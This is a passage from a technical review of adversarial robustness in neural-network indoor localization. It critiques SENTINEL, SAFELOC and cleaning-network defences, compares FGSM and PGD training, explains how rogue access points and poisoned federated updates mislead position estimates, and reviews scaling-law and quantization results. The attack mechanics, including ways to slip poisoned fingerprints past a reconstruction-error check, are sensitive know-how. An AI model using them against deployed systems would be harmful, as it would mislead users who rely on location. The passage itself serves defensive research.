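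The results with real transmitters are harder to interpret because the attack was small but the benefit of FGSM training was large. The training cut SENTINEL's error by 56 percent in these tests, although the rogue transmitters affected at most five readings per fingerprint.

Differences between phones could explain much of the FGSM-trained version's advantage. All the training data came from one Motorola phone, while the tests used eight devices. Moving the readings up and down by 10 dB during training resembles switching phones, so it may teach tolerance of new devices as well as of attackers. The paper's tests without any attack support this. The FGSM-trained version already had the lowest error in those tests, and its errors varied less from phone to phone than those of the version without adversarial training. Gufran and colleagues put its advantage over the other versions at up to 1.48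 to 2.43 times, counting both average and worst-case errors. With real rogues, the advantage in average error was about the same, at 1.51 to 2.27 times.

RSSRogueLoc includes fingerprints taken with no rogues present. Subtracting each network's error on those from its error with five rogues would show how much of the error comes from the attack rather than from unfamiliar phones. Until that comparison is made, the result is better evidence that FGSM training improves localization in general than that it protects against evil twins.

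The improvement without an attack is unusual. In the off-device system discussed earlier, adversarial training made the network less accurate on clean signals. SENTINEL had only five training fingerprints per reference point, which may be so few that almost any sensible variation would have helped.

### Why FGSM training did better than PGD training

In SENTINEL, FGSM training gave better protection than PGD training, even against PGD attacks. This is unexpected because PGD is normally the stronger attack. The next table gives mean errors at ε = 0.1, again as multiples of the FGSM-trained version's error under the same attack.

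| Attack | FGSM training | PGD training | MIM training | No adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.35 |
| PGD | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.40 | 2.75 |
| MIM | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.71 |

PGD training cut the error under PGD attacks by 39 percent compared with no adversarial training, but FGSM training cut it by 64 percent. MIM training reduced the error under MIM and PGD attacks but increased it by 12 percent under FGSM attacks.

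Gufran and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. They argue that multi-step attacks make complicated changes that blur the differences between reference points, and that a network trained on them becomes too specialized. FGSM's single step is simpler and keeps training stable.

Overfitting is plausible with so little data, since SENTINEL has about 6,600 parameters for every training fingerprint on the 64 m path. But this explanation depends on the PGD and MIM examples being valid, and the printed formulas give reason to doubt that they were.

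The PGD formula divides the gradient by the square of its length. The length of each step is then ε divided by the length of the gradient, so steeper gradients give smaller steps. With ε = 0.1 and 203 readings, a gradient of length 10 would move a typical reading by about 0.07 dB, and one of length 0.1 would move it by about 7 dB. Gradients usually shrink as a network learns, so the attack would be weak early in training and strong later. With no limit on the total change, ten of the larger steps could change a reading by 70 dB and wipe out most of the information about the position.

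The printed MIM formula lowers strong readings at every step, so it would produce examples that look more like readings from a phone with a poor antenna than like an attack. This could be why the MIM-trained version had the highest error of the four without an attack. If the code instead follows the standard definitions, this explanation fails and overfitting becomes a more likely cause.

Another possibility is that the altered fingerprints stay the same throughout training. According to the paper, the group first builds a database of clean and altered fingerprints, then turns them into images and trains the capsule network on those. Fixed fingerprints would soon stop being the worst case, because the network's weak points move as its weights change. This would weaken PGD examples more, since they are fitted more closely to one particular network. FGSM examples would still add useful variation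 when their directions are out of date, because FGSM moves every reading by the full 10 dB. This explanation is a guess, since the paper's formula for the training error would also fit altered fingerprints recalculated at every round.

Gradient masking could also favour the FGSM version. A network trained on one-step attacks can end up with misleading gradients at the original fingerprint while remaining vulnerable a short distance away. A proper PGD attack usually exposes this, but the attack as printed never recalculates the gradients, so it would be misled in the same way as FGSM. A good result against it would therefore be weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

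Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in AdvLoc, so the Colorado State result is less likely to come from a simple coding error. But both groups' PGD formulas omit the sign function, which may explain both results.

SENTINEL's errors stopped rising once about half of the access points were under attack. Gufran and colleagues interpret this as resilience to large attacks, but the network had trained with all the access points attacked at the same strength as in the test, so the largest attack was the one most like its training data. Attacks on a few chosen access points were less like the training data, and a real attacker is more likely to use those.

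Two small experiments would help decide between the explanations. One is to train a version with each reading randomly raised or lowered by 10 dB. If it matches the FGSM version on clean signals, the gain there comes from variety in the data. The other is to attack the FGSM version with standard PGD, started from several random points within the limit. If the error then rises well above that of the PGD-trained version, FGSM training gave much less protection than the table suggests.

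### SAFELOC and poisoned training data

Everything so far assumes that no one has tampered with the training data. In *SAFELOC*, Singampalli and colleagues consider federated learning, where many phones help train one network without sending their fingerprints to a server. The server gives each phone a copy of the network. The phone collects fingerprints, labels them with the locations the network estimates, and trains its copy on them for five rounds. It then returns the new weights, which the server combines with those from other phones into an updated network for everyone.

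An attacker can alter a phone's fingerprints before training or attach false positions to genuine ones, which is called label flipping. Both are forms of data poisoning, and they affect every user of the shared network, even those far from the attacker. FEDLOC, a three-layer network trained by plain averaging, had a mean error 3.5 times as high after label flipping and 6.5 times as high after training on altered fingerprints. The group calls altering fingerprints a backdoor attack, a term that more often means training a network to respond to a secret trigger.

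Phones that don't belong to an attacker might cause similar harm. If an evil twin access point misleads a phone that labels its own fingerprints, the phone will train on the wrong positions even though it has no malware. The SAFELOC experiments cover only phones whose owner is the attacker.

SAFELOC's shared encoder has layers of 128, 89 and 62 units. The 62 outputs of the last layer feed both the decoder, which rebuilds the fingerprint, and the classification layer, which predicts the reference point. The table compares SAFELOC with five other systems.

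| System | Parameters | Time per estimate (ms) | Protection against poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFELOC | 41,094 | 64 | shared encoder, weighted combination |
| FEDCC | 42,993 | 67 | server groups similar updates and drops outliers |
| FEDHIL | 97,341 | 84 | server averages only selected weights |
| ONLAD | 130,185 | 87 | separate detection network |
| FEDLOC | 137,801 | 135 | none |
| FEDLS | 282,676 | 103 | separate detection network |

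SAFELOC had the lowest mean and worst-case errors, although FEDLS has almost seven times as many parameters and takes 61 percent longer. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking. FEDCC is nearly as small as SAFELOC but was weak against altered fingerprints, and FEDLOC, with more than three times SAFELOC's parameters, had the highest errors.

The published count of 41,094 parameters may not include the whole network as described. Based on the layer sizes, the encoder alone would have 43,173 parameters in the building with 203 access points and 60 reference points. Adding the classification layer and a decoder that outputs all 203 readings would bring the total to 90,267. The total for the building with 78 access points would be 60,032. If the decoder reuses the encoder's weights in reverse, the totals fall to between about 33,000 and 47,000, which would be consistent with the published count.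 The difference matters because a chip with 64 KB of RAM could not hold 90,267 parameters even at 8 bits.

The times may also be misleading. Kargar-Barzi and colleagues ran a network about ten times as large as SAFELOC's on an inexpensive phone in 51 microseconds, over a thousand times faster than SAFELOC's 64 milliseconds. Most of SAFELOC's time is therefore probably software overhead rather than arithmetic, and different software could change the order of the table.

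Training on the device takes more memory than running the network. The group trains with Adam, which requires storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages. At 32 bits per value, 41,094 parameters need 642 KiB, excluding activations. A phone has plenty of memory for this, but it exceeds the 512 KB of RAM on the largest microcontroller in the Bristol list. A wristband could run the trained network, but the training would have to be done on phones.

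#### How SAFELOC detects and limits poisoned data

The phone calculates the mean squared error between the received and rebuilt fingerprints and flags anything above 0.1. Singampalli and colleagues describe this as a tolerance of 10 percent, but it is much looser because the readings are on a scale from 0 to 1, where squaring shrinks the differences. If an attacker changes every reading by 10 dB, or 0.1 on this scale, and the decoder recovers the unaltered readings perfectly, the mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, a tenth of the threshold. The attacker would have to change every reading by about 32 dB to reach the threshold.

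Five evil twins in a list of 203 access points could never push the error over the threshold, because even if each changed its reading by the full 100 dB, the mean squared error would be 5/203 = 0.025. The code may take the square root before applying the threshold, since that would lower the limit to a change of about 10 dB on every reading, which is closer to the description.

The group also chose the threshold of 0.1 by trying several values on the same five buildings and kinds of attack it later used for testing. Choosing the threshold on some buildings and testing it on others would show whether 0.1 works elsewhere.

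Label flipping leaves the fingerprint intact, so this check can't catch it. The server instead compares each returned weight with its current value and multiplies it by

S = 1 / (1 + |returned weight − current weight|)

Suppose the current weight is 0.10, five honest phones return 0.12 and a dishonest one returns 0.50. The formula multiplies the honest weights by 0.98 and the dishonest one by 0.71. The average is then 0.158, compared with 0.183 without this scaling. The attacker still has a noticeable effect because the formula shrinks a weight sharply only when it has changed by much more than 1, and most weights in a trained network are smaller than that.

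The published formula then adds the adjusted weights to the current ones. Taken literally, this would roughly double every weight each round, even without an attacker, so the software presumably averages the two sets.

In tests, SAFELOC still had a mean error 1.33 to 5.9 times lower than that of the other systems when the attacker altered fingerprints, and 1.2 to 2.11 times lower under label flipping. Its highest mean error was 4.38 m, under the strongest label flipping. Errors stayed stable as the group grew from six phones, one of them dishonest, to 24 phones, 12 of them dishonest.

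The mild correction to the weights may have coped with half of the phones being dishonest because the attacks were weak. Each dishonest phone trained for only five rounds at a low learning rate, so its weights could not change much. An attacker who ignores those settings could return any weights, or choose fingerprints that both mislead the training and pass the decoder's check. *SAFELOC* also doesn't test the shared encoder and the weighted combination separately, so a designer who can use only one of them can't tell which to choose.

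### Cleaning the fingerprint with a separate network

SAFELOC combines cleaning and localization to save space. Two designs from Xi'an Jiaotong University instead use a separate network to clean the signal before localization. *Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks Using DCGAN* describes one that removes an attacker's changes from CSI. *TransGAN-Based Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes adv-LG, a transformer-based defense for RSS fingerprints.

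Both use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces data and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that data from real data. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to an attacker. In a cleaning system, the generator learns to turn an altered fingerprint into one that passes as genuine. After training, a device usually needs only the generator, so the discriminator adds to the computation needed for training but not to the memory used on the device.

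The main advantage of a cleaner is that a building operator could add it to a system already in use without changing the localization network, and could replace the cleaner when new attacks appear. Adversarial training would mean replacing the localization network.

On a small chip, though, even a simple cleaner takes up much of the memory. One that compresses 203 readings to 64 numbers and expands them again has 26,251 parameters, or 26 KiB at 8 bits. For the 520 access points of *UJIIndoorLoc*, the same design has 67,144 parameters, which is too many for 64 KB even without the part that calculates the position. A transformer would probably need more memory, because if it treats each access point as a separate element, every attention layer compares 203 × 203 = 41,209 pairs.

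An attacker with the weights of both the cleaning and localization networks can calculate gradients through the pair, so a test that attacks only the localization network will overstate how well the cleaner works. Cleaning can also introduce errors, because readings from an unfamiliar phone or a moved router may look like tampering. A generator trained on one phone could "correct" them to a familiar fingerprint from the wrong place.

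### Who has tested these designs

CALLOC, SENTINEL and SAFELOC all come from Sudeep Pasricha's group at Colorado State University. Gufran co-wrote all three, and his 2025 dissertation presents capsule networks, curriculum-based training and saliency-based federated learning (SAFELOC's method of weighting updates) as parts of one collection, SPARK. FEDHIL, which appears in the SAFELOC comparison, is earlier work by the same group, as is VITAL.

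Researchers can easily tune their own system better than the systems they compare it with, because they know it better. SENTINEL and SAFELOC also use the same experimental routine, with walking paths in five buildings and training data from one Motorola phone. A flaw in this routine would affect both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two laboratories.

AdvLoc and the two cleaning systems show that other groups have also found defences worth building. They don't confirm the Colorado State figures, because they use different networks and, in two cases, CSI instead of RSS. A direct check would be fairly easy, since the Colorado State group gives a public GitHub repository as the source of RSSRogueLoc. Another laboratory could train a plain fully connected network and a capsule network on the same fingerprints, give both the same adversarial training, and report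 their errors in metres under standard attacks. Testing 8-bit copies of both would add little work and would cover the versions a small device would run.

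## Whether resistance to attack needs a larger network

Adversarial training adds no parameters to a network, but it makes the task harder because the network has to give the right location for every fingerprint an attacker could produce. This may require a more complicated boundary between places.

### Why a region can take more parameters than a point

Suppose a phone hears two access points. In the kitchen, a less sensitive phone measures -80 and -80 dBm, and a more sensitive one measures -40 and -40. In the hall, a phone measures -58 and -62. A single unit can classify all three fingerprints correctly with the rule "hall if the first reading is more than 2 dB above the second". But an attacker can cause an error by moving the two readings slightly more than 1 dB each in opposite directions, and no other straight boundary that separates the rooms withstands a larger change.

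If the attacker can change each reading by up to 8 dB, the rule "hall if the first reading is between -69 and -49 dBm" still works. But this rule has two thresholds, so the network needs two hidden units and an output unit, which raises the number of parameters from 3 to 9.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the numbers of filters and units, and trained each size on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. The attacks could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 30 dB for RSS readings.

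The small networks could learn the digits from clean images, but after training against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, they gave the same answer for every image. Accuracy under attack rose with network size, jumping from about 10 percent, which is chance, to about 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reaching about 95 percent at around 3 million. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read these sizes off the published graph.

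Other early experiments with adversarial training also found that larger networks resisted attack better. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) reports this for ResNets of 20 to 56 layers, which in their standard form have about 0.3 to 0.9 million parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports it too, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks.

For networks that had no adversarial training, the evidence is mixed. In the 2016 experiments, an intermediate size worked best. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compares networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Attacks affected a 1.5 MB network about as much as a 512.6 MB one, but the two also differ in design. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks resisted gradient attacks better but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. The wider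 networks had smaller gradients, so some of the apparent benefit of size may have been gradient masking.

In a more recent theoretical paper, *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) describe how the network size needed depends on the strength of the attack. They consider networks that must fit every training example and keep the same answer within a given distance of it. They measure the strength of the attack as this distance divided by half the gap between the closest examples with different labels. At a ratio of 1, the regions around those examples touch, so no continuous network can meet both requirements.

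For very small ratios, a robust network needs no more parameters than one that only fits the data, up to logarithmic factors. With 300 fingerprints of 203 readings each, this applies only to ratios below about 1/21,000, which correspond to attacks far weaker than any practical one. At larger ratios, the number of parameters known to be enough grows with the fourth power of the ratio, so doubling the ratio multiplies that number by 16.

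Kim and colleagues also prove a minimum width for the first layer when the limit applies to each reading separately. For ratios above one half, some datasets require as many units in that layer as there are readings, if there are more examples than readings. With 203 access points, the first layer alone would have 203 × 203 = 41,209 weights, slightly more than SAFELOC's published total.

If the closest fingerprints from different places differ by at most 20 dB in any reading, an attack limit above 5 dB puts the ratio above one half. But the proof uses a specially constructed dataset. Real fingerprints depend on the building's layout and may be much easier to separate.

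### How resistance grows with size, data and computation

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the separate effects of network size and training data. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, using 5 to 100 million synthetic images and PGD training. For images of fixed quality, the training objective on attacked test images followed

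loss = A / p^a + B / n^b + E

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Adding parameters reduces only the first term. If n is small, the second term dominates and a larger network helps little.

Their best network classified 73.71 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The formula predicts a maximum of about 90 percent, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misread it too. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters scored about one percentage point higher than an earlier one with 267 million, which was too large for its training data.

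The most useful finding for a small device is that halving the network from its best size requires only about 10 percent more training computation, if the smaller network trains on more data. But even the smallest network in these tests was about three times as large as SENTINEL's, and a building operator can't easily collect millions of fingerprints.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image models. On average, the attacks' success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two figures partly measure the same effect.

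The attacks were patterned masks, random changes, added objects and style changes. They had no perturbation limit and did not use gradients, so they resemble the effects of a changed building or an unfamiliar phone more than an attack by someone who has the network's weights.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how much computation it took to adversarially train text classifiers based on Pythia, a family of language models, until attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The computation grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of the computation used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

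Defending a larger model therefore took relatively less compute, but even the smallest model reached the target. The choice of training attack mattered more than model size, since no model reached the target after training against a weaker attack. However, these are language models, and none of this recent work covers networks small enough for a microcontroller.

### The bound of Bubeck and Sellke

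Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower limit on the sensitivity of a network that has few parameters relative to its data. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it, with both changes measured as straight-line (Euclidean) distances.

For example, changing 203 readings by 0.1 each gives a total change of 0.1 × √203 = 1.42, while changing five readings by 0.1 each gives 0.22. If a network scales positions on a 64 m path to the range -1 to 1, one unit of output is 32 m. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the attack on 203 readings can then move the estimate by at most about 46 m, and the attack on five readings by at most about 7 m.

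The bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

Lipschitz constant ≥ (m / σ) · √( n · d / p )

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of readings in each and p the number of parameters. The noise level σ² is the mean squared error that the best possible predictor would still have, because similar fingerprints can come from different places. The margin m is how far the network's training error falls below σ². A network can get below the noise level only by partly memorizing its training examples.

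The proof starts with a single smooth function, which on many kinds of high-dimensional data takes nearly the same value everywhere. Its chance of matching the random part of n labels is therefore tiny, roughly e^(-nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so for one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this shows that L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the square root in the bound.

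The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The examples are independent, and their labels lie between -1 and 1 and contain some noise.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of them rarely stray far from their average, or they are a mixture of groups that each do.
- There are enough examples for the margin m and the number of groups.

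For a single group and a 95 percent guarantee, the last assumption requires at least about 50,800 examples, even with the largest possible margin. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version that needs about 23,600. *UJIIndoorLoc* has 19,937 training fingerprints, and a single building may have only 300. Both are too small for the theorem to strictly apply, so using their numbers in the formula gives only a rough idea of scale.

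### What the bound gives for fingerprints

The table shows √(nd/p) without any other factors for networks the size of SAFELOC's and SENTINEL's. The "dimensions" column lists the full length of the fingerprint first, then smaller values.

| Training data | Dimensions (d) | 41,094 parameters | 2,117,687 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UJIIndoorLoc*, 19,937 fingerprints | 520 | 16 | 2.2 |
| | 27 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
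| | 10 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| One building, 300 fingerprints | 203 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| | 10 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

With the full length, the smaller network looks very sensitive on *UJIIndoorLoc*. A network would need 19,937 × 520, or about 10.4 million, parameters to bring the figure down to 1. For the single building, it would need only 60,900 parameters, or 59 KiB at 8 bits each, so the bound barely constrains a small network there.

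The full length almost certainly overstates the number of dimensions. The row for 27 dimensions includes only the access points a phone typically detects in one place, and most of the variation in their readings comes from a few causes, such as the phone's position, its model and the people nearby. The same problem arises with MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels but, by published estimates, only slightly more than 10 effective dimensions. With all 784, the predicted size of a robust network would be 47 million parameters, over 200 times the size at which Mądry and colleagues' networks began to work.

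Isoperimetry is also doubtful for fingerprints. With 203 readings on a scale from 0 to 1 and an isoperimetry constant of 1, isoperimetry would mean that the average of a fingerprint's readings typically varies by only about 0.5 dB from one fingerprint to another. Different phones and places surely cause larger differences. Dividing the data into groups by phone or place would help, but each extra group raises the number of examples required.

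*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption but gives a weaker bound. According to Peter's summary of that line of work, the bound is only √(n/p), again multiplied by the margin, which reduces the figure of 16 to 0.7.

The factors left out of the table lower the figures further. The margin m can't exceed σ², so m/σ is at most σ. If the best possible error on the 64 m path is about 3 m, σ is 3/32, or about 0.09, and the figure of 1.2 becomes about 0.1. In Peter's version with explicit constants, the leading factor is m/512, which reduces even the figure of 16 to at most 0.03. He didn't try to optimize these constants, so the true limit may be higher. His version for networks with several outputs, such as two coordinates, weakens the bound by at most a further factor of √2.

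A low figure doesn't make a network robust, because the bound is only a necessary condition. Peter cites theoretical models, called random features, that stay sensitive however many parameters they have. In practice, too, SENTINEL's two million parameters gave little protection until it had adversarial training.

Pruning raises the minimum sensitivity in Bubeck and Sellke's bound, because p becomes approximately the number of remaining weights when most weights are zero. Distillation doesn't avoid the bound either, because the teacher's size improves it by only a logarithmic factor.

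von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers, including quantized ones. They limit the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer, and replace p with the logarithm of the number of functions the network can represent. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights halves the largest possible value of this logarithm, which lowers the main term of the limit by 29 percent. A real network may be nowhere near the limit, so its resistance need not change by that much.

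In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this average distance increased with network width and then leveled off. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether the law fails for data with few effective dimensions, and fingerprints are probably data of this kind.

### Few fingerprints limit robustness in another way

A network needs more examples to resist attacks on fingerprints it has never seen, even though fewer examples look like an advantage in the bound because they leave fewer noisy labels to memorize. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites a 2018 proof that, for simple data in bell-shaped clusters, robust classification can need about √d times as many examples as ordinary classification. For 203 readings, that is a factor of about 14, but it is only a rough guide for fingerprints because the proof concerns that simpler kind of data.

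SENTINEL's training fingerprints all come from one phone. Adversarial training at 10 dB protects the region within 10 dB of each fingerprint, but another phone's fingerprint can lie well outside that region even before an attack. A larger network would still lack training examples from other phones. Fingerprints from more phones would help, and synthetic ones like those Wang generated for CHISEL might too, if they reflect real differences between phones.

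### Can a small localization network be robust?

The main reason to think a small network could resist attack is that localization in a single building is a small problem. The training set may have 200 times fewer examples than MNIST, and the fingerprints probably vary in only a few ways. Small errors under attack are also tolerable. Moving an estimate to the next reference point adds about a metre of error, whereas in most of the image results any change of label counts as a complete failure. If the attacker has only a few transmitters, the network also has fewer altered fingerprints to handle.

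However, PGD training failed on the smallest networks even on MNIST, an easy task with only ten classes. A building can have 60 or more reference points only a metre apart, with similar fingerprints, and Kim and colleagues' results allow for resistance to involve the largest trade-off there. Malware that controls every reading would make the task harder. A site such as *UJIIndoorLoc* has many more places to distinguish, and the Bristol networks lost accuracy there even without an attacker.

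In one building, against an attacker with a few transmitters, the shortage of varied fingerprints probably limits resistance more than a network size of 41,094 parameters does. Network size is more likely to matter at a large site, or against an attacker who can change every reading. The image experiments are better evidence of this than the figure of 16, which depends on assumptions that fingerprints probably don't meet.

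## What quantization, pruning and distillation do to adversarial robustness

A compressed network usually starts as a larger one, so its resistance to attack depends on both its final size and what compression changes. Almost all measurements of how quantization, pruning and distillation affect this resistance come from image recognition, where the usual attack changes each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proportion of a 100 dB range of RSS readings is 3.1 dB, less than a third of the weakest attack that Gufran and colleagues simulated.

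### Rounding as a defence

Rounding removes a change only if the altered reading rounds to the same value as the original. The phones in *UJIIndoorLoc* already round to whole dBm, which can remove changes of less than 1 dB. The table shows how other step sizes affect two larger changes, assuming the original reading is equally likely to lie anywhere within its step.

| Bits | Step (dB) | Effect of a 2 dB change | Effect of a 10 dB change |
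|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 | moves 5 or 6 levels | moves 25 or 26 levels |
| 4 | 6.7 | moves one level in 30% of cases | moves one or two levels |
| 2 | 33.3 | moves one level in 6% of cases | moves one level in 30% of cases |

Rounding to 8 bits leaves a 10 dB attack almost intact. Rounding to 4 bits can't remove it either, because 10 dB is larger than the rounding step. Rounding to 2 bits would remove it in 70 percent of cases, but would also give the same value to genuine readings up to 33 dB apart.

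Rounding enlarges a change that crosses a boundary to a full step. If an attacker changes 203 readings by 2 dB each, 4-bit rounding removes the change in about 142 of them and enlarges it to 6.7 dB in the other 61. The changes still total about 406 dB, as they would without rounding, so a unit that weights all readings equally gains no protection on average. An attacker who can alter only a few access points would pick readings close to a boundary.

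Access points that the phone can't detect are an exception. Their reading of -100 dBm is the lowest level, so 4-bit rounding hides any change below 3.3 dB and 2-bit rounding any change below 16.7 dB. In *UJIIndoorLoc* this applies to about 490 of the 520 readings. A designer could get the same benefit by treating everything below -90 dBm as undetected, without rounding the stronger readings. Neither method stops an evil twin that transmits at normal power.

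Input rounding gave almost no protection against a strong attack when Lin, Gan and Han (2019) tested it on photographs in *Defensive Quantization*. They reduced each colour channel to 5 bits, which makes the steps between values about as large as the changes the attack makes, and then smoothed the image. Accuracy under PGD went from 1% to 2% on CIFAR-10 and from 5% to 3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

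### How a change grows inside the network

Quantizing the activations means rounding again after each layer, where the attacker's change may already be larger. If L₁ is the most that the first layer can stretch a change, L₂ the most that the second can, and so on, the whole network can stretch it by at most

L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₖ

With a factor of 1.2 per layer, this limit is 2.1 after four layers and 165 after 28. A change too small to affect rounding at the input can therefore cross a rounding boundary in a later layer. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification.

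They measured it in a Wide ResNet, an image network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of filters. They ran 128 photographs and their attacked copies through the first layer and calculated

D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A holds the activations for the original image and A′ those for the attacked one. Rounding the activations to 3 bits made D smaller for attacks of up to 3 on the 255-point scale and larger for stronger ones. In VGG-16, another image network, D also grew from layer to layer, and it grew faster with fewer bits.

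A change of 3 out of 255 corresponds to 1.2 dB, so a 10 dB attack would be well within the range where rounding does harm. But localization networks have fewer layers in which a change can grow. In *SAFELOC*, for example, a fingerprint passes through only four layers to produce the position estimate.

Rounding only the weights has a much smaller effect. Suppose a unit sums 203 readings with weights between -0.5 and 0.5 and an average size of 0.25. A 10 dB attack can move the sum by 203 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 5.1. Rounding to 8 bits changes each weight by at most 0.002, so it changes the 5.1 by at most 203 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.04, or less than 1 percent. With 4-bit weights the limit is 13 percent, but the actual change would be smaller because most of the rounding errors would cancel.

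### Two early experiments that disagree

Lin and colleagues quantized the activations of the Wide ResNet, which had no adversarial training, and attacked it with FGSM at the usual perturbation limit of 8.

| Bits | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 |

At 5 bits, accuracy under attack fell by 9 points while clean accuracy was almost unchanged, so testing only on clean images would not have shown the loss. VGG-16 lost 25 points at the same precision.

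Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, used the same photographs and an attack of about the same size, and found hardly any such loss. They trained a smaller convolutional network separately at each precision, leaving the first and last layers unquantized. The table gives accuracy in percent. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without a random starting point. SPSA and ZOO estimate the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it directly.

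| Attack | 32 bits | 4-bit weights only | 4-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 88 | 79 |
| FGSM | 12 | 19 | 18 | 66 |
| BIM | 7 | 8 | 6 | 66 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 73 | 56 |

The two results disagree less than they appear to. Under PGD, even the full-precision Wide ResNet had only 1 percent accuracy. It reached 39 percent under FGSM because FGSM is a weaker attack, so most of the accuracy it lost to quantization would have been lost to a stronger attack anyway. Bernhard and colleagues' network had low accuracy even under FGSM, so quantization could not reduce it much further. Neither experiment shows how quantization affects a network that was robust beforehand.

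In an appendix to *Defensive Quantization*, Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against PGD, once at full precision and once with 2-bit activations. Quantization lowered clean accuracy from 83.5 to 79.0 percent, accuracy under PGD from 50.5 to 48.9 percent, and accuracy under attacks designed on another network from 65.6 to 59.4 percent. The quantized network kept most of its robustness, but it was trained with the rounding in place. Quantizing it after training would probably have reduced its robustness more.

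The recommended version of CHISEL, Wang's phone network, has 4-bit weights and full-precision activations, as in the third column of the table above. Quantization alone probably doesn't make such a network much easier or harder to attack.

### Gradients that quantization hides

The last two columns of Bernhard and colleagues' table contain some high figures that come from failed attacks. ZOO estimates the slope for each pixel by moving it slightly up and down:

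slope ≈ ( F(x + h) − F(x − h) ) / 2h

where F is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce and h is a small step. Suppose a network rounds RSS readings to 4 bits and h is 1 dB, so that the attacker compares two readings 2 dB apart. In 70 percent of cases both fall on the same level and the estimated slope is zero. In the rest they are a full step apart, and the slope comes out 3.3 times too steep. ZOO therefore seldom finds a useful direction.

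SPSA changes all the pixels at random and works better on uneven slopes. It cut the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88 percent to zero, while ZOO left it at 73 percent. Rounding only the weights doesn't create these steps, and ZOO succeeded every time against the network with 4-bit weights.

The 1-bit network had 66 percent accuracy under FGSM and BIM but only 11 percent under Carlini-Wagner. It was somewhat harder to attack than the full-precision network, since successful Carlini-Wagner attacks needed a total change to the input about a third larger. It had also lost 10 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs.

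The function that limits the activations can also hide gradients. Lin and colleagues reproduced an earlier design that passes activations through tanh, a curve that flattens at both ends, before rounding them to 2 bits. Its accuracy was 71.0 percent under direct PGD but 61.6 percent under attacks designed on a different network. A direct attack has more information and should lower accuracy more, so the higher accuracy under direct PGD is a sign of gradient masking. The version described above, which cuts activations off at 0 and 6, showed no such sign.

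A similar comparison is relevant to SENTINEL, CALLOC and AdvLoc, which all rely on FGSM training. Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet this way and measured 94.2 percent accuracy under direct FGSM but only 51.7 percent under transferred attacks. (They report the same figure, 51.65, for another network in the same table, so one of the two may be a copying error.) Starting each training attack from a random point removed the problem. Testing the localization networks with transferred attacks would take little effort and would show whether they have the same problem.

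### Networks on microcontrollers, and attacks that carry over

Engineers usually quantize microcontroller networks to 8 bits after training. An attacker who has the full-precision original, perhaps because the developer published it, may use it to attack the 8-bit copy. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested both this method and direct attacks on networks built for microcontrollers. One was a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, and two used the depthwise separable layers that also appear in small localization networks. None had adversarial training at this stage.

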